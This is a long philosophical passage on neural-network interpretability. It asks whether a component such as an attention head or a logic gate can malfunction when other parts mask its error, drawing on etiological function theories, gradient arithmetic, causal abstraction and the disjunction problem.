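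Neander's definition does not apply to networks as it stands, because networks have no genotype. Nicholas Shea's theory is broader. Iwan Williams, who later proposed deployment functions as an alternative to this whole approach, sets out Shea's theory in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). The paper lists three processes that can stabilise a behaviour: natural selection, a contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. If a rat presses a lever more often because doing so has brought it food, getting food counts as success for that behaviour.

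Shea calls an outcome a task function if a system reaches it across a range of conditions and one of these processes has stabilised it, or if someone designed the system to reach it. Task functions belong to whole systems, while a component gets its job from how it helped the system reach the outcome that feedback reinforced.

### Why a right answer does not remove the standard

A left kidney that has stopped working has failed even if the right one keeps the blood clean. An etiological theory explains this by tracing the left kidney's function to what such kidneys did in the person's ancestors, which doesn't depend on what the right kidney does now.

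The same reasoning applies to a name mover head. Suppose training kept the head's weights as they are because copying the right name improved the network's predictions on many sentences. On one prompt, the head attends mostly to "John", but other heads outweigh it and the network correctly answers "Mary". That answer doesn't change what happened during training, so the head has still failed to do its job on this prompt, and the other heads have masked the error.

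If functions are roles, it is unclear whether a head that always attends to "John" on a given prompt has the capacity its job requires. On an etiological theory, it doesn't matter whether the head could have done better on that prompt, or that the prompt is new. Millikan suggested that new items can take their functions from the mechanisms that produce them, so an activation that has never occurred before can have a function if training shaped the head that produces it.

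History also helps to sort parts into types. Neander's definition refers to "items of X's type", and the obvious predecessors of an attention head's type are the same head in the same layer at earlier steps of training. Researchers can identify these without first deciding what the head does. Directions in activation space are harder to trace because the direction that carries some information can change during training.

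All of this depends on the assumption that training keeps a component because of what the component does.

### Whether gradient descent selects components

Developers train networks by gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, and a loss function scores it with a single number, which is lower for better predictions. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and every parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *The New Associationism* (2026) stresses that this procedure scores the system on individual pairs of inputs and outputs, and that it computes the gradient for all the parameters at once.

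Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nonetheless call gradient descent a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. They concede that mutations are random and weight changes are not, but think this is irrelevant because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) makes a similar comparison with selective breeding, where people also steer the variation.

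These replies explain why directed change might count as selection, but they do not identify any rivals to select among. Justin Garson's theory needs fewer rivals, because he argues that selection requires only that some things last longer than others, even if none of them reproduce, as when a brain keeps some of its connections and loses others. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training in much this way, with gradient descent strengthening some patterns of weights inside a single large network and weakening others.

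Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which two ways of solving the same problem existed in one network and only one survived. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its training examples, reaching 100% accuracy on them but doing badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, and then the memorising components disappeared. Nanda and colleagues traced the disappearance to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks weights. Errors in the network's predictions don't explain the removal, because the memorising components gave right answers on the training data.

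Rivals may be unnecessary in any case. On Shea's theory, feedback can stabilise a behaviour in a single learner, and a network's parameters do change in response to feedback. The more serious doubt is whether the feedback concerns the component. By the chain rule, the gradient for a parameter w inside a head is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂h) × (∂h/∂w)

Here L is the loss, z is the network's logits and h is the head's output. (With many logits and head outputs, this becomes a sum of such products.) The factors measure how the parameter affects the head's output, how that output affects the logits, and how the logits affect the loss. None of them measures whether the head attended to the right name. If attending to the wrong name lowered the loss, gradient descent would strengthen that behavior instead.

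This doesn't rule out functions for components. Natural selection depends on whole animals reproducing, yet their hearts still have functions. In one respect, gradient descent is more specific than natural selection. A harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one, whereas backpropagation computes a separate gradient for each parameter while holding the others fixed. So training can give a component the job of affecting the output in some way, but it can give it the job of tracking a property only insofar as tracking it improves the output.

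### How strongly training corrects a compensated error

Other components can make an error nearly harmless to the output. Training then corrects it only weakly, and for the usual loss function one can calculate how weakly. Cross-entropy loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token. The network computes p from the logits:

p = e^z / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where z is now the correct token's logit and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Substituting this into the loss gives

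L = −z + log Σ e^(zⱼ)

and differentiating with respect to z gives

∂L/∂z = −1 + e^z / Σ e^(zⱼ) = p − 1

The gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the correct logit. The gradient's size is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and fifty times smaller, 0.01, when p is 0.99. The correction to each component that affects the correct logit is proportional to this size.

Suppose a head contributes −1 to the logit difference when it should contribute 0. If only two answers are possible, p depends only on the total logit difference. The table shows what happens as the other heads contribute more towards the right answer.

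| Other heads' contribution | Total with the error | Probability of the right answer | Push | Fall in loss if the error disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.380 |
| +3 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.078 |
| +5 | +4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| +7 | +6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The third row is the earlier example of heads that contribute +3, +2 and −1. The head's error is the same size in every row, but correcting it lowers the loss about 33 times as much in the first row as in the third.

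The push never reaches zero here, and small pushes can add up. Fifty prompts with p at 0.99 together push as hard as one prompt with p at 0.5. Many developers also use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so small gradients do not always mean small steps. The effect of one input depends mostly on how its push compares with the pushes on the same parameters from all the other inputs. If a name mover's weights help on thousands of sentences and cause an error on a few that other components compensate for well, those few sentences will hardly change the weights.

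A small gradient does not by itself show that a component has no job. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* notes that gradients are large when a network's predictions are far from the best possible and small when they are close. In a well-trained network, they are therefore small even for the most useful components. Useful components differ from useless ones in what would happen if they changed. If a name mover head stopped copying names, the loss would rise on many sentences and further training would push the head back toward copying them, much as selection removes harmful mutations from a species. But on inputs where other components fully compensate for a change in a component, the loss does not rise, so training does not reverse the change.

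### What this means for the sameness detector

In case 1, further training would probably remove the masked error, because the same defect causes visible errors on other inputs. Suppose that the gates are smooth enough for gradient descent to adjust them, and that the circuit gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer gate C computes. Gate B₁ receives the pair (1,1) on four inputs. On three of them, (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,1,0), the right answer has a probability of only 0.01, and each input pushes B₁'s output towards 1 with a strength of 0.99. On (1,1,1,1), B₂'s error masks B₁'s, so the right answer has a probability of 0.99 and the push is 0.01 in the opposite direction. The pushes therefore total 2.97 towards correcting the gate and 0.01 against.

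Nothing similar happens in case 3, where C receives a 1 for a pair if either the gate or the AND unit outputs 1. A smooth version of this rule is a + b − ab, where a is the gate's output and b is the AND unit's. Its derivative with respect to a is 1 − b. On (1,1) the AND unit outputs 1, so the derivative is zero and no gradient reaches the gate. Training therefore does not push the gate to detect sameness by itself. By the same calculation, it does not push the AND unit to output 1 on (0,0), where the gate already does.

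Whether the gate malfunctions then depends on how training arrived at this circuit. The table compares three possible histories.

| How training produced case 3 | Verdict if the whole history counts | Verdict if only recent history counts |
|---|---|---|
| The gates and the AND units developed together | No malfunction: each always covered its own kind of matching pair | No malfunction |
| The gates came first, with the defect, and the AND units developed later | No malfunction: the gates never signalled (1,1), so training cannot have kept them for doing so | No malfunction |
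| The gates once signalled sameness on every pair, then lost (1,1) after the AND units took over | Malfunction on (1,1), always masked | No malfunction: the gates have lost that job, as penguins' forelimbs lost the job of flying |

In the second history, it is natural to call the AND units a correction, but that does not make the gates faulty on an etiological theory. The wrong answers pushed the gates towards signalling (1,1), but the theory requires a history of success at doing so.

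A defender of masked errors could object that outputting 1 on (0,0) lowered the loss *because the two values were the same*. The right answer depends on whether the values match, not on whether both are zero, so the match is part of why the gate survived. This supports the claim that the gate's 1 signals sameness, but it doesn't show that the gate should output 1 for every matching pair. A kitchen smoke alarm is there to detect fires, but it has not failed if it stays silent while the bedroom alarm detects a fire in the bedroom.

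The third history has a counterpart in a real network. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes a language model in which places in the hidden state were reserved as flags for certain features. During training, the model came to depend on the flags, and its own redundant representations of the same features eroded. Whether those older representations are now broken or merely retired depends on how much of the history counts. They seem retired, since nothing in the network's current behaviour requires them.

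On etiological theories, then, some masked errors are much easier to count as malfunctions than others. A name mover that errs on an unusual prompt has failed to do its job, because its usual behaviour lowered the loss on many other prompts. If other parts have compensated for a part's errors from the start, that part has no such job to fail at.

### Predicting words and pleasing raters

Even when training gives a component a job, philosophers disagree about what that job is. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores serve as the reward.

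Williams gives an example in which the two stages set different standards. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people have not heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is right if its task is to predict what people write and wrong if its task is to state facts. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true.

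The choice of standard can even reverse the judgement of whether a component made an error. Suppose one component of this model carries the information that the capital has moved, and later layers override it. If the task is prediction, the component supported the wrong answer and the later layers masked its error. But if the task is to state facts, the component supported the right answer and the network's output was wrong.

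In pretraining, moreover, the best prediction is usually not a certainty. Suppose that a token follows a certain context in a fraction q of cases. The gradient on its logit is p − 1 in those cases and p in the rest, which averages to

q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p = p − q

If a token follows 80% of the time and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the token's logit is +0.1, so gradient descent lowers the logit. A component that lowers the logit of the most likely word would then improve the prediction. GPT-2 small's negative name movers might have this job. If so, their contribution towards the wrong name would not be an error, even on prompts where the network gives the right name.

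Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call next-token prediction a model's proximate function and ask whether it also has an ultimate function that concerns the world. They think RLHF can provide one. Developers often instruct the raters to prefer truthful answers, so the feedback depends partly on the facts, and a model that then produces a falsehood has failed at something training rewarded. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that fine-tuning can select internal states for contributing to truthfulness, which then becomes part of their standard of correctness. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that a function directed at the world is hard to find in pretraining alone, though Coelho Mollo and Millière allow exceptions. A model that learns to predict the moves of a board game may have to learn the rules,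 and so acquire the function of predicting legal moves.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges this use of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. It argues that these theories' requirement of a selection history is harder for language models to meet than the theories' defenders assume. It concludes that after pretraining, a model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects the activations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolved to feed and flee, whereas a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

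The two positions differ when raters are mistaken. Suppose raters share a false belief, one component represents the truth, and the network gives the answer the raters prefer. If training gave the component the job of tracking the world, it has done its job. If training gave it the job of tracking what people believe, it has failed, and the rest of the network has masked the failure.

On this narrow point the conference paper has the stronger case, because RLHF would reward the false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people often rely on borrowed connections too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because we learned about it from others. That reply shows that the model's states can be *about* the world, but not whether training rewarded them for being true when the raters were wrong. The objection is also weaker when a program checks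 the answer, for instance by running code the model wrote, because the reward then doesn't depend on what a rater believes.

The dispute matters little for the indirect object task. How often a name occurs is a fact about the text, so pretraining could have given GPT-2 small's name movers the job of copying the name that occurs only once.

### The same weights without the training

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of a man. This "Swampman" would behave just as the original did, but would have no evolutionary past and would never have learned anything. If functions come from history, none of its parts would have a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that the case is especially relevant to AI systems, which are highly organised but did not evolve.

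Suppose that a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of GPT-2 small. Unlike the weights in a copied file, these would not derive from the trained ones. On every prompt, the accidental network would compute the same activations as the trained one. Patching and ablation would give the same results in both, and a repair that worked in one would work in the other. Yet on an etiological theory, a name mover that attends to "John" malfunctions in the trained network but not in the accidental one. This difference would not help a researcher predict or fix either network's mistakes.

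Shea accepts that Swampman's states would at first have no settled content. As Landau and Keren report, he thinks they could acquire it once Swampman had interacted with its surroundings and feedback had stabilised its successes. The accidental network could do the same if someone kept training it, but many networks run with fixed weights and learn nothing lasting from use. Its operators might still keep it running because it answers well. That would resemble another of Shea's processes, contribution to the system's own survival, and the name movers could gain functions from their part in it, though they would have none on the first day.

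This result is strange but not absurd. A perfect copy of a banknote isn't money if it didn't come from the central bank, and history could matter to malfunction in the same way. The analogy is less convincing because interpretability researchers don't need to know a network's past as much as shopkeepers need to know a banknote's. Researchers sometimes study how a circuit formed, and they have better records than biologists because developers can save a network's weights at intervals during training. But they often look for errors in a finished network without consulting those records.

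### Trying to do without history

Some philosophers respond to Swampman by defining functions without reference to history. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that this is hard to do, using the theories of Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay as the main examples. Schroeder holds that something has the function of behaving in a certain way if a regulatory system steers it towards behaving that way. Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it.

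Both theories rely on dispositions, meaning what a thing would do under certain conditions, and Hundertmark's objection is about which conditions count. Sugar wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because we ignore the film. But a knight in armour is arguably not vulnerable, because we take the armour into account.

If a part's function and content depend on its actual surroundings, it can lose them too easily. A blindfold prevents the visual system from correcting its states to match the scene, so on Schroeder's theory those states would stop representing anything. On Nanay's theory, an animal that could not reproduce whatever it did would lose the representations that guide its actions, although it clearly still acts.

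If instead only standard conditions count, with healthy eyes, adequate light and a working body, the contents are stable, but standard conditions have to be defined. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible definition is that they are the conditions in which everything works as designed. In biology, that means working as natural selection shaped it to work, so the contents depend on history again.

For a gate, the surroundings are the rest of the circuit. On Nanay's idea, the gate's job in case 1 depends on whether outputting 1 on (1,1) would help. With the actual B₂ in place, it would help on three inputs and do harm on (1,1,1,1). In case 3, with the AND unit in place, it would make no difference on any input. So if the actual surroundings count, a gate does not have the job of signalling (1,1) wherever another part compensates for its failure to do so, and there is no masked error. If the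 standard conditions are instead a sound B₂ and no AND units, the gates in both cases are at fault on every (1,1) pair, but nothing in the circuit shows that these are the standard conditions.

Hundertmark considers three replies. The least promising, in Hundertmark's view, is for a defender of ahistorical theories to accept that contents appear and disappear as circumstances change. In a network, this would mean denying that a component can make an error that the rest of the network masks.

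Another reply assigns functions to types of part rather than to individual parts. Hundertmark considers this the most promising reply, but it brings back the problem of sorting attention heads into types. Researchers could look for corresponding heads across several networks trained from different random starting points, but they would still have to match the heads largely by behaviour.

The remaining reply is that there are standard conditions, but they do not depend on history. This reply may be more available for networks than for minds. A theory of how minds come to have content cannot appeal to anyone's intentions, because intentions already have content, whereas a theory about networks can appeal to the purposes of the people who use them. But, as with deployment functions, the sameness detector's purpose does not settle whether the standard circuit has AND units. Researchers could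 stipulate an answer, but two who stipulated different answers would disagree about whether the gate in case 3 has failed, even if they agreed about every output of every part.

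## The view that error exists only relative to a chosen description

Such disagreements are to be expected if error depends on how one describes a network. Geiger and colleagues defend a similar view. If a description fits a network exactly, every part behaves as described, so no part is in error. A part can be wrong only by the standard of a simpler description that fits less well, and one needs a reason to prefer that description. They base this argument on an account of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm.

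### When a network implements an algorithm

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. The sameness detector is a causal model with seven variables, and a neural network is one with many more. To show that a network implements the detector, a researcher needs a map from the network's states to the detector's variables.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Two neurons in the first hidden layer compute max(0, A₁ − A₂) and max(0, A₂ − A₁). Both are 0 if the two bits match; otherwise one is 1 and the other is 0. The map therefore sets B₁ to 1 when the two neurons are equal and to 0 otherwise. Two more neurons give B₂ in the same way, the output gives C, and the map ignores the second hidden layer.

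The effects of interventions must match as well:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the simpler model, and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the final values of all the variables, τ maps between their states, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the simpler model. Suppose the input is (0,1,0,0), for which the right answer is 0. A researcher sets the first two neurons to 0, the value both have for a matching pair. In the detector, the corresponding intervention sets B₁ to 1, which changes the answer to 1. The network's answer must also change to 1. If the results match for all such interventions, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network.

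Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that the trained network known to implement the sameness detector does so only if one first rotates its activation space, so that variables correspond to directions instead of neurons. They count this as implementation, but that makes what a network implements depend on which maps between activations and variables one allows.

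### Why an exact description contains no errors

Suppose a network fits the detector almost perfectly, but one pair of different objects puts it into the state it usually has for matching pairs, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that part of the network misrepresents this pair as the same. We can also write a second model in which B₂ follows the sameness rule except on this pair, where it takes whatever value the network gives it. This second model fits the network exactly. According to Geiger and colleagues, it is strictly speaking the model the network implements, and nothing in it goes wrong.

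One can redescribe any supposed error as correct behavior by adding what the part does on that input to the part's rule. The extreme case is the network's list of weights, which describes the network perfectly, so the network cannot deviate from it. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some descriptions priority over others that may be more accurate.

In case 1, B₁ and B₂ can be described exactly as NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, or less exactly as sameness detectors that fail on (1,1). Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measure how well such descriptions fit using interchange intervention accuracy. An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have on another input, and the accuracy is the share of these interventions after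 which the network and the algorithm used to describe it give the same output.

For B₁ in case 1, the NOR description scores 100%. The sameness description predicts the wrong output whenever either the pair that supplied B₁'s new value or the pair that B₂ is receiving is (1,1), but not both. If all inputs are equally frequent, this happens in 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of cases, so the description scores 62.5%. Geiger and colleagues mention three possible reasons to prefer it: it may be simpler, it may predict better, or the network may tend to be corrected towards it.

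### Testing the reasons

Simplicity does not clearly settle case 1. A sameness gate is more complicated than a NOR gate, since case 3 needs a NOR gate, an AND unit and a way of joining them to do the same work. But a circuit with three gates of one kind is more uniform than a circuit with two kinds.

A simple rule is more helpful when exceptions are rare. Imagine a gate that compares two objects, each with one of 100 possible values. It outputs 1 for every matching pair except (37,37), and 0 for everything else. "The two are the same" is shorter than "the two are the same, unless both are 37", and it is right about 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs. But an exception to the shorter rule isn't necessarily a mistake. The rule that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" is simpler than the same rule with a list of irregular verbs, yet someone who says "went" has not made a mistake.

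Choosing the simplest description may also leave many candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logic gates and enumerated possible explanations of how they worked. One network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. It contained 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations per sub-network. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation.

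The argument from prediction is that researchers see only a small part of a network's behaviour and want to know how it will behave on new inputs. A child who has learned sameness in general, for example, should be able to solve the task with arrows after solving it with faces. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that knowing a language model's internal mechanisms helps with such predictions. On inputs unlike those the researchers had studied, features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted whether its answers would be correct better than features chosen without regard to causal role.

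This is a good reason to look for algorithms inside networks, but a weaker reason to prefer an algorithm that fits less well. Suppose the gate with 100 values receives a new value, 101. Under both descriptions, it should output 1 for (101,101). The descriptions differ only on (37,37), where the exact one is right. Leaving out a known exception therefore does not improve any prediction. A simpler description predicts better only when the alternative has been fitted too closely to a small sample. In case 1, prediction is a reason to prefer the NOR description, because the gates output 0 for the only matching pair without zeros.

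Masked errors are a particular problem for forecasts of this kind. One of Huang and colleagues' methods checks whether the algorithm's key variables are present in the model. If one of these variables had a wrong value and later layers compensated for it, the method would predict a wrong answer even though the model would give the right one.

A tendency towards correction is a stronger reason than the other two, because it can explain why an exception counts as an error. Geiger and colleagues cite Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022), which holds that a representation's content is whatever it is likely to indicate better after learning from errors, "if it is revised at all". Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a big kitty. On this theory her concept already meant *cat*, because she would predictably learn to tell the two animals apart. The theory also gives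 the right result for irregular verbs, because children who say "goed" move towards "went".

By this standard, the gates in case 1 are faulty sameness detectors, even on (1,1,1,1), because further training would push them towards signalling (1,1). In case 3, training would not change the gates, so their output on (1,1) does not count as an error.

However, Buckner's theory does not carry over easily to the parts of a network. It concerns whole agents, and it excludes supervised learning because the person who supplies the right answers has already done what the theory is supposed to explain. Next-token prediction is closer to what Buckner has in mind, since the text itself supplies the next word. But Buckner says that frogs that never stop snapping at pellets as if they were flies lack this kind of content altogether, and a model with fixed weights seems to be in the same position. One could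 reply that what matters is how the model *would* change if training continued. Even then, training has little to correct when the answer is right, so the theory supports the existence of masked errors mainly where the same defect causes visible errors elsewhere.

### Whether the choice is about the network or the researcher

How further training would change a gate and how well a given description fits are facts about the network and its training, regardless of the researcher's interests. But how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. Geiger and colleagues accept this because they think good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them.

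Pîslar and colleagues describe a network using different algorithms for different inputs, and posit no internal structure at all for some inputs. They do this because of a trade-off: a description that posits no internal structure is trivially faithful, but the more structure it posits, the more chances it has to be inaccurate. When an algorithm doesn't fit an input, this approach treats the network as doing something else on that input, not as making an error.

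Ordinary computers raise a similar problem. We can say that a machine has broken down only if we assume that it computes a particular function. If it computes a different one, the breakdown may be part of its normal operation. Saul Kripke argued that many accounts of computation therefore cannot say, without circularity, which function a physical system computes. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computing can avoid the circularity. People can in any case consult the design documents for a manufactured computer, but no such documents exist for the parts of a trained network.

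This view does not make claims about errors arbitrary. Calling B₁ a sameness gate with a fault on (1,1) implies that it is right on the other three pairs, which anyone can check. In case 1, the choice of description matters little, because someone who instead calls B₁ a sound NOR gate in a circuit that needs a sameness gate would replace the same part. In case 3, one description implies that the gates should be replaced and the other that they should be left alone, although the answers are right either way.

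### When every answer is right

In case 1, behaviour alone shows that the gates are not sound sameness detectors, because six answers are wrong. Masking removes this evidence. In case 3, a description with two sound sameness gates predicts all 16 answers, and so does a description with two NOR gates and two AND units. Those answers cover every possible input, so a researcher has to intervene inside the circuit to tell the two descriptions apart.

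Suppose the researcher runs the circuit on one input but replaces the first gate's output with the output it gives on another input, leaving the AND unit unchanged. If the gate detected sameness correctly, C would receive a 1 whenever the first pair of the other input matched.

| First pair of the other input | Gate output copied from it | What C should receive | Original first pairs for which C does receive it |
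|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 1 | 1 | All four |
| 0,1 | 0 | 0 | All except 1,1 |
| 1,0 | 0 | 0 | All except 1,1 |
| 1,1 | 0 | 1 | Only 1,1 |

The prediction holds in 11 of the 16 combinations, and in all 16 if the researcher copies the outputs of the gate and the AND unit together. The two units together are therefore a sound sameness detector, but the gate alone is not. The experiment does not show whether the gate is faulty or shares the work with the AND unit, since both descriptions predict every number in the table.

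Pîslar and colleagues faced the same problem with a trained model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers perfectly, so its answers could not show whether it added the first two numbers first or used another order. Interventions showed that the numbers were still separate up to layer 4 and that the model had the complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, adding the first two numbers first fitted better than the other orders, but not perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, though one could instead call the cases that did not fit errors in a partial sum that later layers correct.

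The results of interventions also depend on which maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task implements *every* algorithm for that task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments with complex maps, even language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for indirect object identification. This is a particular problem for masked errors, because if a network always answers correctly, an error that appears under one map can disappear under a more complicated one.

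Many researchers therefore allow only linear maps, but these can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They found two directions that seemed to contain it, because intervening on them could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map had linked two directions, one that merely separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changes the answer. A researcher who trusted this variable could report masked errors in something the model hardly uses.

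### Representation without the possibility of error

Geiger and colleagues need a less exact description partly because they require representations to be able to misrepresent. Someone who drops this requirement can accept the exact description of case 1 and still say that the gates represent whether both bits are 0.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops this requirement. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

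People often justify the requirement by saying that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman objects that the same representation can lead to success or failure. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto who always aligns it the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do as well as anyone while staying on them. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state, although by definition nobody can know something false.

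The highway map shows that a mostly inaccurate representation can support success, as masked errors require. But the driver never consults the inaccurate parts, so nothing has to compensate for them. A masked error would be more like the driver reading the wrong turning off the map and being corrected by a passenger who knows the way. The example also doesn't show that something can represent without being *able* to misrepresent, since this map does misrepresent most of Toronto. One could also reply to the point about knowledge that the belief could have been false, and then it would not have been knowledge.

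Even if Yetman is right about the requirement, the question about B₁ remains. If all pairs are equally frequent, its output in case 1 removes all uncertainty about whether both bits are 0 and about 31% of the uncertainty about whether they match, so it carries information about both. On (1,1), its output of 0 is true if it means "not both 0" and false if it means "not the same".

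## Is the part mistaken, or have researchers mislabelled it?

If a state occurs both when it should and when it arguably shouldn't, researchers can either say that it is sometimes false or widen its meaning until it is always true. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how to choose between these interpretations.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose a certain brain state occurs when you see a horse, and one night a cow in a dark field causes the same state. We would normally say you mistook the cow for a horse. The simplest causal theory of meaning doesn't allow for this mistake, because it holds that a state means whatever regularly causes it. Horses and some cows at night both cause this state, so it means "horse or cow at night", which is true of the cow in the field. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that such a theory cannot account for error, the same problem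 that arose with the electrical outlets that look like faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this "disjunction problem" to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

Fodor objected that counting only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight, determines at most what the state means in daylight. It doesn't explain why the state means the same thing in the dark, when cows cause it too.

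Fodor's own solution is that the state means the cause on which its other causes depend. Cows at night trigger the state only because horses do, so if horses stopped triggering it, the cows would stop too. But a person who learned to recognise cows in the dark would still recognise horses, so the state means "horse". The theory helps less with gate B₁ in case 1, which outputs 0 for pairs that differ and also for (1,1). An engineer can change the gate's output for any one pair without changing the others, so none of the causes depends on another, and the theory gives no reason to call the 0 on (1,1) an error.

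### Horses inside a network

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies the problem to interpretability. Wentworth imagines an image generator with a direction in activation space that stands for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the generator treats the animal as a horse and cleans up the picture to show one. A researcher who searches for a direction that is active if and only if a horse is present will miss this one. A researcher who finds it anyway may wrongly conclude that it is polysemantic, meaning that it has several meanings, when it has a single meaning that the network sometimes misapplies.

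Some components respond to unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, that responds to both web styling and conversational prose. Another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The network is very unlikely to be mistaking a web page's formatting for a conversation. An error is a reasonable guess in the case of the cow, because a cow in the dark looks like a horse. But the resemblance doesn't prove an error, since treating large grazing animals alike might help the network.

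A commenter on the dialogue proposed looking at what the observer predicts next. Suppose someone is about to shine a torch on the animal. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the state may simply mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and sees a cow, the observer was wrong.

This gives researchers something to check, such as whether the image generator goes on to draw a mane or horns. But it also means that many masked errors no longer count as errors. If later layers detect the horns and the finished picture shows a cow, the horse direction hasn't led to a bad prediction. One could reply that the direction would have led to a bad prediction without the later layers. But then, as with ahistorical theories of function, one has to explain why a network without those layers is the right standard.

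The proposal works best for a network's final output, since nobody has a record of what an intermediate layer should have predicted.

### Who fixes what a signal means

Etiological theories allow a horse detector to fail at its job, but their proponents still have to decide whether that job is to detect horses or horse-like shapes. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander settle such questions differently. The standard example is a frog that darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal that its prey-catching system consumes, or uses to act.

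On Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a signal means whatever had to be true for its consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers survived. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means "food here". Neander, in work from 2013 and 2017, starts from the producer instead. Evolution can select a visual system only for responses the system can produce. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so the signal means "something small, dark and moving here".

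| Cause of the signal | Millikan: "food here" | Neander: "something small, dark and moving here" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True |
| A small pellet rolling past | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | False | False |
| A large worm lying still, in a frog with brain damage | True | False |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus do snap at experimenters' hands. The worm example is hypothetical, but it shows that neither theory always implies more errors than the other.

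In *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), Neander objected that Millikan's theory makes meanings too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a fly with a crow standing nearby, so on the theory the frog's visual signal would mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the signal could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to information about infections and crows, which it is not. On this reply, the producer of the signal helps determine its meaning, and Millikan rejects the reading of her theory on which only the consumer matters.

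In a neural network, the producer is whatever computes a signal, and the consumers are the later parts that use it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *DECODE* between input-based and output-based methods of labelling components. A label based on the inputs that activate a component is close to what Neander's theory requires, while a label based on the component's effects is closer to what Millikan's requires.

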